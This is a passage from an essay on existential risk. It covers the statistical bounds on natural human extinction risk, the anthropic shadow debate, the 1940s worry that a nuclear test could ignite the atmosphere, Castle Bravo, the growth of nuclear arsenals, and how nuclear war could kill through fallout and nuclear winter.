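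Ord's ceiling of 1 in 2,000 per century is lower than either bound above, but the evidence for it is weaker. The ceiling corresponds to 1 in 200,000 a year, which has a relative likelihood of 37% by the same calculation. If the true risk were twice as high, humans would still have had about a 14% chance of lasting this long.

Humanity's long survival cannot by itself set a lower limit on natural extinction risk. Survival is most likely when the risk is zero, so the record fits a tiny risk at least as well as a moderate one.

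### When did the record begin?

A longer record gives a tighter bound, so the result depends on which ancestors we count. The table gives the bounds for four starting points that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly bound at 0.1 | Yearly bound at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
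| Early *Homo sapiens* fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The shortest record requires the fewest assumptions, because the Ethiopian fossils have the anatomy of modern humans. The Moroccan fossil may have a more primitive braincase, so using it means assuming that people with somewhat different skulls, and perhaps different brains, faced the same extinction risk as later humans. Starting from the split with the Neanderthals extends that assumption to ancestors who were not yet *Homo sapiens*. The two-million-year record extends it to the whole genus, including early members with much smaller brains and simpler tools.

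Early humans were probably easier to wipe out than we are, and if so, their survival is even better evidence that natural risk is low today. But a genus survives as long as any one of its species does, and several human species often lived at the same time. All of them except ours have died out. The figure of 1 in 870,000 is therefore better evidence about the risk that every human species dies out than about the risk to any particular one. Following only our own line of ancestors doesn't solve this problem, because everyone alive has an unbroken line of ancestors, however dangerous the past was.

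### The anthropic shadow

The main objection to the track-record argument is that only survivors can study their species' past. They will always find that their ancestors survived, whether the risk was low or their ancestors were lucky. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark made this objection about disasters that would destroy all life on a planet. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), they wrote that our survival does not seem to rule out such disasters happening as often as every 10,000 years in a typical region of space, because the Earth could have been extremely lucky.

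*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) named the effect and illustrated it with a simple model, in which a supereruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Among 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. Adding the 500 planets with no eruption gives 550 planets where people are still alive, and 50 of these, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who estimated the risk from that frequency would get 9% instead of 50%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5.

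The underestimate grows as the disaster becomes deadlier. For events certain to kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They think the problem mainly affects hazards whose frequency we estimate from traces on Earth, such as supereruptions. Astronomers can count asteroids and exploding stars directly, so those estimates depend less on our survival.

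To avoid the bias, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If disasters often destroyed planets and stopped new ones from forming, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed late, which suggests that such disasters are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom calculated that they happen less than about once in a billion years at any given place.

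In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005), the physicist Adrian Kent replied that this reasoning fails for most disasters. An asteroid, for example, cannot destroy a planet that does not exist yet. If a danger begins only when a planet forms, early and late planets are equally likely to survive for any given time, so the formation date is not evidence about the danger. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes in the first version, and they use the formation date only for vacuum collapse, which would wipe out whole regions of space. For other dangers, they rely on the survival of other planets and very old stars.

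Tegmark and Bostrom also used their result to estimate an upper bound on a human-made risk. Some people feared that particle accelerators could trigger a vacuum collapse or a similar disaster. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, by one estimate at least a thousand times as often, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the accelerator risk below 1 in a trillion a year. Kent replied that on cautious assumptions the natural collisions might be only ten times as frequent, and that even 1 in a trillion may be too high when the whole future is at stake. This method works only when similar events already happen in nature, and nothing like a nuclear war ever has.

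### Four ways observers might arise

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far the selection effect could distort their bound. They supposed that a species must reach a further stage, which they call observerhood, before it can collect and analyse evidence about its own survival. They recalculated the likelihood of each extinction rate using only histories in which humans reach that stage before dying out. The result depends on how long humans take to reach it, so they tried four models of that timing.

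In the simplest model, observers arise through one chance step, such as a mutation that makes complex language possible. The step has the same probability, *θ*, every year. The corrected likelihood, slightly rearranged, is

e^(−*μt*) × [1 + (*μ*/*θ*)(1 − e^(−*θt*))]

The part in square brackets is the correction. If the step usually comes quickly, *θ* is large and the correction is close to 1, so the original bound barely changes. If the step is very slow, the correction grows but never exceeds 1 + *μt*. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, *μt* is 13.8, so the correction can raise the relative likelihood from one in a million to at most about fifteen in a million. Raising the extinction rate by 20% is enough to bring the likelihood back to one in a million. In the worst case, both bounds rise by less than a factor of two, the cautious bound from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000 and the bound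 at 0.1 from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000.

The bias stays small because a species that faces a high risk of extinction can produce observers only if it does so quickly. Suppose observers normally take a million years to arise, but species typically last only a thousand. Nearly all species would die out before producing observers. The few that did produce them would take about a thousand years on average, so those observers would see a short history. Humanity's history is 200,000 years long, much longer than we should expect if we had survived a high risk by luck.

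Two other models make early observers less likely. In one, the yearly chance of the step rises over time, for example because a growing population produces more new ideas. In the other, several steps must happen in order. With two steps and the same rates as before, a typical observer would still look back on only about 2,000 years. The bias becomes serious with many more steps. For a 200,000-year past to be typical at a rate of 1 in 14,000, observers would need about 16 steps, and their chance of arising within the first 10,000 years would be less than one in a trillion.

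The bound can fail completely in the remaining model, in which observers always take a fixed time, *τ*, to appear. They cannot appear early by luck, so they all see a past at least that long, whatever the risk. The corrected likelihood is therefore e^(−*μ*(*t* − *τ*)), and only the years after *τ* count as evidence. If observers always take 195,000 years, only 5,000 years count, and the bound at 0.1 weakens from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 2,200 a year. If they take the full 200,000 years, there is no bound.

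Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that a fixed wait before observers appear is implausible, because chance affects almost every biological and cultural change. If the extinction risk were 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving a 200,000-year wait would be about 1 in 500 million (they give 1 in 200 million). Anyone who believes that humanity survived such odds would also have to believe that the chance of observers appearing early was even smaller. As evidence that timing can vary, they point out that modern behaviour, such as making art and advanced tools, became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago but appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago.

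This evidence is indirect, since making cave art requires far less knowledge than dating fossils. Farming also began separately in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests that a cold, unstable climate may have held everyone back. That would be closer to a fixed wait. Still, a shared delay like this would weaken the bound much only if it made early observers almost impossible.

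### Does the bias exist at all?

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the record needs no correction, even with a fixed wait. In his view, our beliefs should depend on the evidence we have, and it makes no difference that we could not have observed our own extinction.

Thomas compares two studies of people who eat a Mediterranean diet. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who follow it, their long lives are almost no evidence about the diet, because the researcher chose them for being old. If the researcher instead picks ten young people on the diet at random and all of them reach 100, that is excellent evidence that the diet helps people live longer. Critics of the track-record argument treat humanity as if someone had picked it for its long survival, and Thomas sees no good reason to do so.

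The eruption model shows where he thinks the critics go wrong. Suppose people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. They know that each eruption leaves a 10% chance of survival, and they want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Among survivors, a history with exactly one eruption is about four times as common if the chance is 1 in 2. This effect, the anthropic shadow, seems to favour the higher risk. But surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely at the lower risk (about 39%) as at the higher one (0.14%). Together, the two effects favour the lower risk by about 72 to 1, the same ratio the people would have found by counting eruptions and ignoring their own survival.

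Thomas finds the same mistake in the four models. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume that humans survived long enough to become observers, but that survival is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. The full evidence is that humans have lasted 200,000 years and became observers within that time. The likelihood of both is e^(−*μt*) multiplied by the chance that a species which lasts that long produces observers. This chance does not depend on the extinction rate *μ*, so it does not affect the comparison between rates. If observers always take 200,000 years to arise, a species with observers must have survived that long, which would be unlikely if the yearly risk were high.

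In an earlier online essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Toby Crisford (2022) reached a similar conclusion with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If survival were no evidence of which gun the player had picked, the player should not care which gun to use in a second round. But players who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while those who switch have about a 1 in 1,000 chance.

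The dispute is not completely settled. Crisford found that the anthropic shadow returns if there are a great many inhabited planets and we reason as if we were picked at random from only the observers who live at the same stage of their planet's history as we do. With enough planets, some observers will reach that stage whatever the risk. If the group also includes people from earlier stages, the shadow disappears. Crisford points out that Bostrom himself had argued against trusting conclusions that depend so heavily on the choice of group. Thomas's own argument relies on the principle that we should use the ordinary probability of a chance event even when the event affects how many people will ever live. Some philosophers reject this principle.

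Thomas has the better case, because the shadow depends on a special choice of group that nobody has justified. But even if he is wrong, correcting for the shadow changes the track-record argument's bounds by less than a factor of two, unless early observers were almost impossible.

### Evidence from other species

Extinction rates in other species provide a check that depends much less on our own luck, since we could be here whether or not most of them had survived. The highest mammal estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list is 1.8 extinctions per million species a year, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for a single species. Another estimate, from fossils, is about 1 in 2.5 million. Both are well below the bound of 1 in 87,000, but the higher one is slightly above the bound of 1 in 870,000 from the genus *Homo*. The mammal evidence therefore supports the looser bounds better than the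 tightest one.

Our extinct relatives are a closer comparison. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median for hominins, the group made up of humans and their closest extinct relatives, is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. These lifespans suggest an extinction rate of roughly 1 in a million a year. This seems higher than the rate for a typical mammal, but our own species probably drove some of the others to extinction, so part of the rate may reflect early human-made risk.

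Extinction rates from other species are more likely to overstate the natural risk to humans today than to understate it. A mammal that lives in one forest can die out when the forest does, but humans live on every continent and eat almost anything. Humans are also large and reproduce slowly, which tends to make a species more vulnerable, but our numbers and range probably matter more.

Mass extinctions are far rarer. The fossil record contains five major ones in the last 541 million years, or 18 counting lesser events, which is still only one every 30 million years. Of the individual natural hazards that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list, only supereruptions may happen more often than once in 87,000 years, with one every 17,000 years on the higher estimate. At that frequency, at most about one in five could cause extinction without the risk exceeding the bound of 1 in 87,000.

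### Risks the record does not cover

The bound applies only to extinction. A disaster that permanently ended civilisation could leave people living as hunter-gatherers, as they did for most of the last 200,000 years. Farming societies have existed for only about 10,000 years. If we apply the same test to that period, the bound on the risk of their permanent collapse is weaker, at about 1 in 4,300 a year, or 2.3% per century. The total existential risk from nature could therefore be much higher than the extinction risk, although nothing in the record suggests that it is.

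The bound also covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen. If technology has made people safer from a hazard, the old limit still holds, and the risk is now further below it. But we can't infer anything about the risk of nuclear war from 200,000 years without one, because nobody had nuclear weapons for nearly all of that time.

The survival record still gives some information about natural hazards that modern life has made worse. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated that, for natural disease to pose a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction every year, modern conditions would have to have multiplied the old risk by at least 14 to 870. Dividing 1 in 1,000 by each upper bound on the yearly natural risk gives 14 for the cautious bound of 1 in 14,000, 87 for the bound of 1 in 87,000, and 870 for the tightest bound of 1 in 870,000. The true multiplier would have to be larger, because each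 bound covers all natural hazards and disease can account for only part of the total.

The calculation cannot show that the risk from disease is lower than 1 in 1,000 a year. But even with a multiplier of 14, about 93% of a risk that high would come from modern conditions, and so be human-made.

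## What changed with the first nuclear weapons?

The first nuclear explosion, a test code-named Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Scientists had imagined a world-ending explosion decades earlier, but no country had enough weapons to threaten the whole species until the 1950s. Large numbers of people came to believe in the threat that same decade, mostly because of the hydrogen bomb. Many writers nonetheless date humanity's power to destroy itself to the Trinity test.

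### Fears before the bomb

In *X-Risk* (2020), the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan traces the idea that humans might cause their own extinction back to the nineteenth century. In the Russian writer Vladimir Odoevsky's 1844 story "The Last Suicide", a crowded and despairing humanity fills the Earth with explosives and blows it up. Moynihan distinguishes this idea from religious prophecy, in which the end of the world completes a divine plan, because extinction leaves nobody for whom anything could have a purpose.

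The discovery of radioactivity made such fears more specific. In 1903 the physicist Ernest Rutherford joked that the right detonator might send a wave of atomic disintegration through all matter and turn the globe into helium. Francis Aston was serious when he warned in his 1922 Nobel lecture that an uncontrolled release of nuclear energy might transform all the hydrogen on Earth at once and make the planet shine like a new star. H. G. Wells imagined a different danger in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts that Wells described city-destroying weapons, which he called "atomic bombs". In the novel, a war fought with these bombs ruins civilisation, but the survivors form a world government.

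### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Aston's fear came up again in the summer of 1942, when J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered about eight physicists at Berkeley to discuss the design of an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of the explosion could start a nuclear reaction in the air. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described the episode in a 1991 interview that Horgan (2015) published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer thought it "a terrible possibility" and went to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe did a calculation and found the reaction incredibly unlikely.

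The worry was about nitrogen, which makes up 78% of the air. Atomic nuclei repel each other because they are positively charged, but in a very hot gas some move fast enough to collide and fuse, which releases energy. If this energy heated the nearby air enough to cause more fusion, the reaction could spread through the atmosphere. It could keep going only if fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it.

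The fullest surviving calculation is a classified Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in August 1946. That was a year after Trinity, so nobody used this version to decide whether to go ahead, but Bethe recalled that he and his colleagues had settled the matter before the test.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the two rates. When they were unsure of a value, they chose the one that made ignition more likely. They assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei would fuse if they collided hard enough to overcome their repulsion, and that every fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts, although many would release less.

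The other side of the comparison was the energy lost as radiation. At such temperatures, electrons are separated from their nuclei. The fast nuclei pass energy to the electrons, which emit X-rays when they are deflected by nuclei. As Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry energy away without heating the surrounding air. In a larger fireball, some of the X-rays would hit electrons on the way out, but on average they would gain energy from the electrons and cool the gas even faster.

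Konopinski, Marvin and Teller divided the rate at which the air loses energy by the rate at which fusion supplies it, and called the result the safety factor. If this factor is above 1, the reaction dies out. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a 2026 forum post that answers an AI researcher's use of the Trinity story, works through their report and puts the lowest safety factor at 1.6, at extremely high temperatures. At lower temperatures, the air loses energy thousands of times faster than fusion could supply it.

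A factor of 1.6 is a thin margin, but it applied at a temperature far higher than any bomb could have produced in the air. Nitrogen fusion produces fast helium nuclei that travel about 57 metres through air, so they would carry much of the energy out of a smaller hot region. To start a chain reaction, a bomb would have to heat a sphere of air 57 metres in radius to about 100 billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke write that the air reached only a few million degrees in the real explosions.

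LA-602 estimates that a perfectly efficient bomb would have to split about 1.5 million kilograms of uranium or plutonium to do this. At most 1% of a fission bomb's energy could heat the air in the required way, which raises the figure to 150 million kilograms. The Trinity device released the energy of about 21,000 tonnes of TNT, or 21 kilotons, according to *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device* (2026). Splitting one kilogram of plutonium releases about 17 kilotons, so Trinity split little more than a kilogram and fell short by a factor of about 100 million.

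Later work removed most of the remaining doubt. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse and found that the 1946 report had overestimated it. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood showed that neither the air nor the oceans could support a self-sustaining fusion reaction. The oceans would need about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and starting the reaction would still take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

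### "Three in a million"

The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton and wrote in a 1959 magazine article that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than three in a million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. Buck added that the calculated figure was "slightly less". Popular accounts often report Compton's threshold as the scientists' estimate of the risk. Horgan's article gives the odds as one in three million, about nine times lower.

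Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Nautilus also questions the interview itself, because many of Compton's supposed remarks repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. LA-602 compares the energy gained and lost but gives no probability of ignition.

Buck's figure is therefore poor evidence of what the scientists calculated, but it may still be evidence of how much risk Compton thought acceptable. If so, he accepted a considerable risk. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, even without counting future generations.

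### Was it ever a real risk?

Bad luck could not have made the Trinity test ignite the atmosphere, so the test was not a near miss. Ignition was still a real risk in Bostrom's sense, in which risk depends on what people know, until someone had done the calculation. Testing a bomb without checking would have been reckless.

By July 1945, people on the bomb project differed in how much they worried that the test would ignite the atmosphere. Bethe told Horgan that ignition never crossed his mind at the test, and that he worried instead about the initiator, which he had helped design. Enrico Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, to relieve the tension. Compton had not seen Bethe's or Konopinski's calculations, and Bethe thought the matter still haunted him. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, wondered for a moment whether the atmosphere had ignited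 when the flash lasted longer than he expected.

The remaining risk was that the argument contained a mistake. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts in July. LA-602 ends with a warning that some less simple form of burning might still be possible, and a recommendation for more research. Wiescher and Langanke think that ignition "could not be deemed impossible" before anyone had measured the reaction rates.

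Bethe's confidence still looks justified. Measurements of nitrogen fusion could have changed the 1.6, but they could hardly have made up a 100-million-fold shortfall in the energy needed to heat the air. The remaining possibility was that the physicists had overlooked an entirely different reaction. Nine years later, bomb designers did overlook one in the fuel of an American hydrogen bomb.

### From kilotons to megatons

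A fission bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei. Its power has a practical limit, because a large enough mass of uranium or plutonium starts a chain reaction on its own, which designers must prevent until detonation. The largest pure fission bomb the United States tested, in 1952, yielded about 500 kilotons.

In a thermonuclear (hydrogen) bomb, a fission explosion compresses and heats a second stage that contains fusion fuel. The fuel is made of heavy forms of hydrogen, which fuse far more easily than nitrogen, or of materials that produce them during the explosion. No amount of fusion fuel explodes by itself, so designers can make the second stage much larger or add a third.

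The first full test of this design, in November 1952, yielded about 10 megatons, equivalent to 10 million tonnes of TNT and nearly 500 times the yield of Trinity. The largest human-made explosion, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, yielded 50 megatons, about 2,400 times Trinity. The area that a blast flattens grows more slowly than its energy, because much of the energy goes upwards or destroys places near the centre many times over. The area increases roughly with the two-thirds power of the yield, so the Tsar Bomba could flatten about 180 times as much land as Trinity.

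### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear device called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the designers expected a yield of 5 or 6 megatons, but the device produced 15, about a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

The usual explanation is that the designers misjudged the fuel, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which absorbs a neutron and splits into helium and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily. The designers expected little from the other 60%, lithium-7. But according to The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon*, fast neutrons from the explosion split the lithium-7 too, producing far more tritium than planned. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014)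 notes that the official account of exactly how the scientists miscalculated is still classified.

They also failed to predict where the radioactive debris would go. The device exploded on a coral reef, and the fireball sucked up pulverised coral that later fell as radioactive ash. So much fell on Rongelap, an atoll 110 miles away, that the Americans had to evacuate its people, but they waited two days. In all, they evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders and 28 American servicemen. The ash also fell on 23 Japanese fishermen aboard the *Fukuryu Maru*, 14 miles outside the area the US Navy had marked as dangerous, and one of them died that September. US officials blamed a change in the wind, but a later government study found that the explosion itself had dumped the fallout nearby.

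People often cite Bravo as a reason to distrust the ignition calculation. In *The Precipice*, Ord presents the two as one thermonuclear calculation that the scientists got right and another that they got wrong, though he warns against concluding that the chance of ignition was anything like 50%. The comparison of methods is fair, since both groups had to decide which nuclear reactions mattered. But the Bravo designers wanted their best estimate of the yield, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger. Bravo's yield was two and a half to three times the prediction. An error that large could have eliminated the 1.6 safety margin, but it would have made almost no difference to a shortfall of 100 million.

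Bravo is better evidence about predictions without such a margin. Estimates of the effects of a nuclear war depend on many uncertain quantities, and errors of a factor of two or three in several of them could make the difference between a disaster that most people survive and one that few do.

### How the arsenals grew

At the end of 1945, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it had two. The table shows how its arsenal grew over the next fifteen years, using figures the US government later declassified.

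| Year | American warheads | Total yield in megatons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1950 | 299 | about 10 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | about 340 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | about 20,500 |

In 1950 all the American bombs together had less explosive power than the single hydrogen bomb detonated in the 1954 Castle Bravo test. By 1960 the arsenal had about 60 times as many warheads as in 1950 but 2,000 times as much explosive power, mainly because of the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first fission bomb in 1949 and built up its own arsenal over the same period.

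The number of warheads in the world peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists updates regularly. Most of the decline since then came in the 1990s. Kristensen put the total at 22,600 by 2010, and at the beginning of 2026 it was 12,187, about a sixth of the peak. Russia has 5,420 of these, the United States 5,042, China 620, France 370, the United Kingdom 225, India 190, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea about 60.

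The total includes retired warheads waiting to be dismantled. The number available for use is 9,745 and rising. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) puts the low point at 9,272, in 2017. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that about 4,012 warheads are deployed with missiles and aircraft, including 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert. They expect that new warheads may soon enter the stockpiles faster than Russia and the United States dismantle old ones, which would end the long decline in the total.

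SIPRI and the Federation of American Scientists give the same total, but this is weak confirmation, because Kristensen and Korda work on both estimates. Governments keep the exact numbers secret, and less official information is available than before. New START, the last treaty that limited the American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026, and France announced that year that it would stop publishing figures.

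Warhead counts are only a rough measure of destructive power because warheads vary greatly in strength (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles*, 2026). The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor puts the combined yield of today's usable warheads at more than 135,000 Hiroshima bombs. At 15 kilotons each, that is about 2,000 megatons, or a tenth of what the United States alone had in 1960. More accurate missiles can destroy their targets with smaller warheads, but the average warhead today is still about 14 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

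### How people came to see the danger

After Hiroshima, many people feared for their cities and for civilisation, but fewer feared for the human species. Some governments and scientists proposed international control of atomic energy. Some scientists in the weapons laboratories soon began to ask what a great many bombs would do. *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (Reines, 1947), a Los Alamos report, estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to contaminate the air around the world. In October 1949, when the US government's scientific advisers recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb, Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote that a weapon with no limit to its destructiveness was a danger to humanity as a whole. In February 1950, Albert Einstein warned on television that the hydrogen bomb would make it technically possible to poison the atmosphere and so end all life on Earth.

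Bravo made this fear public. The *Fukuryu Maru* returned to port two weeks after the test, and its crew's illness showed newspaper readers around the world that a bomb could harm people far beyond its blast. The philosopher Bertrand Russell spoke about the danger to the species on the BBC that December, then turned the talk into a statement for scientists to sign. Einstein signed it days before he died, and Russell released it in London in July 1955. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto mentions the Japanese fishermen, warns that a war with many hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and asks governments to renounce war. The physicist Percy Bridgman was one of its eleven signatories. In 1946 he had worried that an underwater test might ignite the sea, and had written that the argument for taking even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe would look very weak to an outsider.

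The Russell-Einstein Manifesto warned of fallout. Later researchers have paid more attention to nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, which nobody had studied by 1955. Russell and Einstein may therefore have been right to fear human extinction without identifying the most likely way nuclear war would cause it.

The German philosopher Günther Anders asked why so few people acted on the danger. In *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), he argued that humans can now make things whose effects they cannot imagine. A person can grieve for one death and perhaps picture ten, but the death of everyone is too large to feel, so it frightens people less than it should. Anders dated the new age from the bombing of Hiroshima because humanity as a whole could now be killed, whereas before only the death of each individual had been certain.

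Jonathan Schell brought the subject to a mass audience in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), first published as articles in *The New Yorker*. His case that nuclear war might cause extinction relied mainly on the damage it could do to the ozone layer. He accepted that nobody could be certain of this outcome, but argued that the uncertainty did not justify taking the risk, because extinction would be irreversible. He saw extinction as a second death, in addition to the deaths of the living, because it would also prevent the birth of everyone who might have come later.

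The astronomer Carl Sagan, one of the scientists who proposed nuclear winter, estimated that loss in *Foreign Affairs* in 1983. He assumed a steady population of about 5 billion, a lifespan of 100 years and another 10 million years for the species, which he took as typical of a successful one. Over that time, 500 trillion people would be born, a million times as many as would die in a war that killed 500 million. The estimate depends heavily on the 10 million years, which is far longer than our extinct human relatives typically survived, but even 100,000 years would leave 5 trillion people unborn.

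The philosopher Émile Torres argues in *Human Extinction* (2023) that people take extinction seriously once they can see a plausible way for it to happen and no longer trust God to prevent it. On this view, fallout from hydrogen bombs mattered more than Hiroshima because it was the first human-made cause of death that seemed able to reach everyone. Moynihan gives more weight to the slow spread of the idea of extinction since the Enlightenment. The two histories are fairly compatible, since many educated people already understood by 1954 that a species could die out, and the Bravo hydrogen bomb test that year gave them a reason to think that humans might wipe themselves out.

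### 1945 or the 1950s?

Bostrom's case for Trinity as the turning point rests on the worry that the test might ignite the atmosphere, but that danger was already almost nil beforehand and ended just after the test. The lasting danger comes from war between countries with large nuclear arsenals, and no country had one in 1945. Two more bombs like those dropped on Japan could have killed hundreds of thousands of people out of a world population of 2.3 billion.

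The best argument for dating the change to 1945 is that the Trinity test proved that fission bombs work, and every hydrogen bomb so far has needed one to set it off. The danger may not have required hydrogen bombs, either. If the greatest threat is smoke from burning cities, several thousand Hiroshima-type bombs could have started the fires, and the superpowers would probably have built that many even without hydrogen bombs.

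But neither country had thousands of bombs of any type until the second half of the 1950s. The number of warheads and their power both grew enormously between 1952 and the early 1960s. Whichever mattered more, if humanity has ever had the means to destroy itself with nuclear weapons, it acquired them in those years. This makes the time since 1945 without a nuclear war between major powers less reassuring. The first decade shows little about how safely countries can live with arsenals large enough to threaten the species, because no country had such an arsenal yet.

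## Could a nuclear war kill everyone?

A nuclear war could kill people through blast and fire, radioactive fallout, a nuclear winter that ruins harvests, and the collapse of trade and public services. The blasts and fallout would do most of their damage in and around the countries at war. A nuclear winter could threaten people on every continent, so the debate about extinction is mostly about smoke from the fires and its effect on the food supply.

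### Blast, fire and fallout

The Hiroshima bomb burned about 13 square kilometres. If the burned area grows in proportion to the yield, a 100-kiloton warhead would burn about 87 square kilometres, and 4,400 of them would burn about 380,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Japan. That is only a quarter of 1% of the world's land, but attackers could aim at the places where most people live. In a 2022 study of nuclear war and famine, Lili Xia and colleagues considered a war of this size, with attacks on the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Britain, France and Germany, and estimated that it would kill 360 million people immediately. No disaster in history has killed so many people so quickly, but about 95% of humanity would survive the explosions.

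When a warhead explodes close to the ground, as Castle Bravo did, most of its fallout comes down within a day. A warhead that explodes higher up, as the Hiroshima bomb did, produces much finer particles that spread more thinly. Fallout also weakens quickly. As a rule of thumb, its radiation drops to a tenth each time its age increases sevenfold, so it is about a hundredth as strong after two days as after one hour, and about a thousandth as strong after two weeks. People who stayed in a good shelter for two weeks would avoid most of the dose.

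The 1983 paper that first calculated a nuclear winter also estimated the fallout from a 5,000-megaton war. In northern regions far from any target, it estimated average doses of up to 50 rads from radiation outside the body, and at least as much again from contaminated air and food. Without treatment, a dose of roughly 400 rads over a short time kills about half the people who receive it. Doses of 100 rads would cause many cancers but leave most people alive, and the southern hemisphere would receive less.

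A weapon designed to contaminate the whole Earth could kill more people than ordinary nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard pointed out in 1950 that a hydrogen bomb with a cobalt casing would produce fallout that stayed dangerous for years. No country is known to have such a weapon, and it would be hard to spread the cobalt evenly enough to reach everyone.

### How smoke could cause a famine

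Burning cities would produce soot, which absorbs sunlight. The soot would cool the ground below and heat the air around it, causing the sooty air to rise. Soot that starts near the top of the troposphere, the layer where weather occurs, can rise this way into the stratosphere, where no rain washes it out. Forest fires have shown this on a small scale. In August 2017, smoke from fires in British Columbia rose from about 12 kilometres to above 20 within a few weeks.

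Whether a war causes a famine depends on a chain of quantities. The number of warheads and their targets determine how many fires start. The fuel in each city and the way it burns determine how much soot the fires make and how high it rises. Rain removes some of the soot, the rest cools the Earth, and the cooling reduces harvests. For the early part of the chain, the calculation is a simple product:

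soot above the rain = number of fires × area of each fire × fuel burned per unit of area × soot per unit of fuel × share that escapes the rain

The most closely studied case is a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty Hiroshima-sized bombs over cities. If each bomb starts a fire covering 13 square kilometres, the total burned area is 1,300 square kilometres. At 16 grams of fuel per square centimetre, the fires consume about 208 million tonnes. As an illustration, if 2% of this fuel becomes soot and rain removes a fifth of the soot, about 3.3 million tonnes remain. If the fires burn only 1 gram per square centimetre, the same assumptions leave about 0.2 million tonnes.

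Even this understates the difference, because a weaker fire's smoke also stays lower, where rain can remove nearly all of it. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues (2020) at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the same war with both amounts of fuel. With 1 gram, the soot quickly left the atmosphere and did not affect the average global climate. With 16 grams, and a hundred simultaneous fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, the soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the Earth for about four years.

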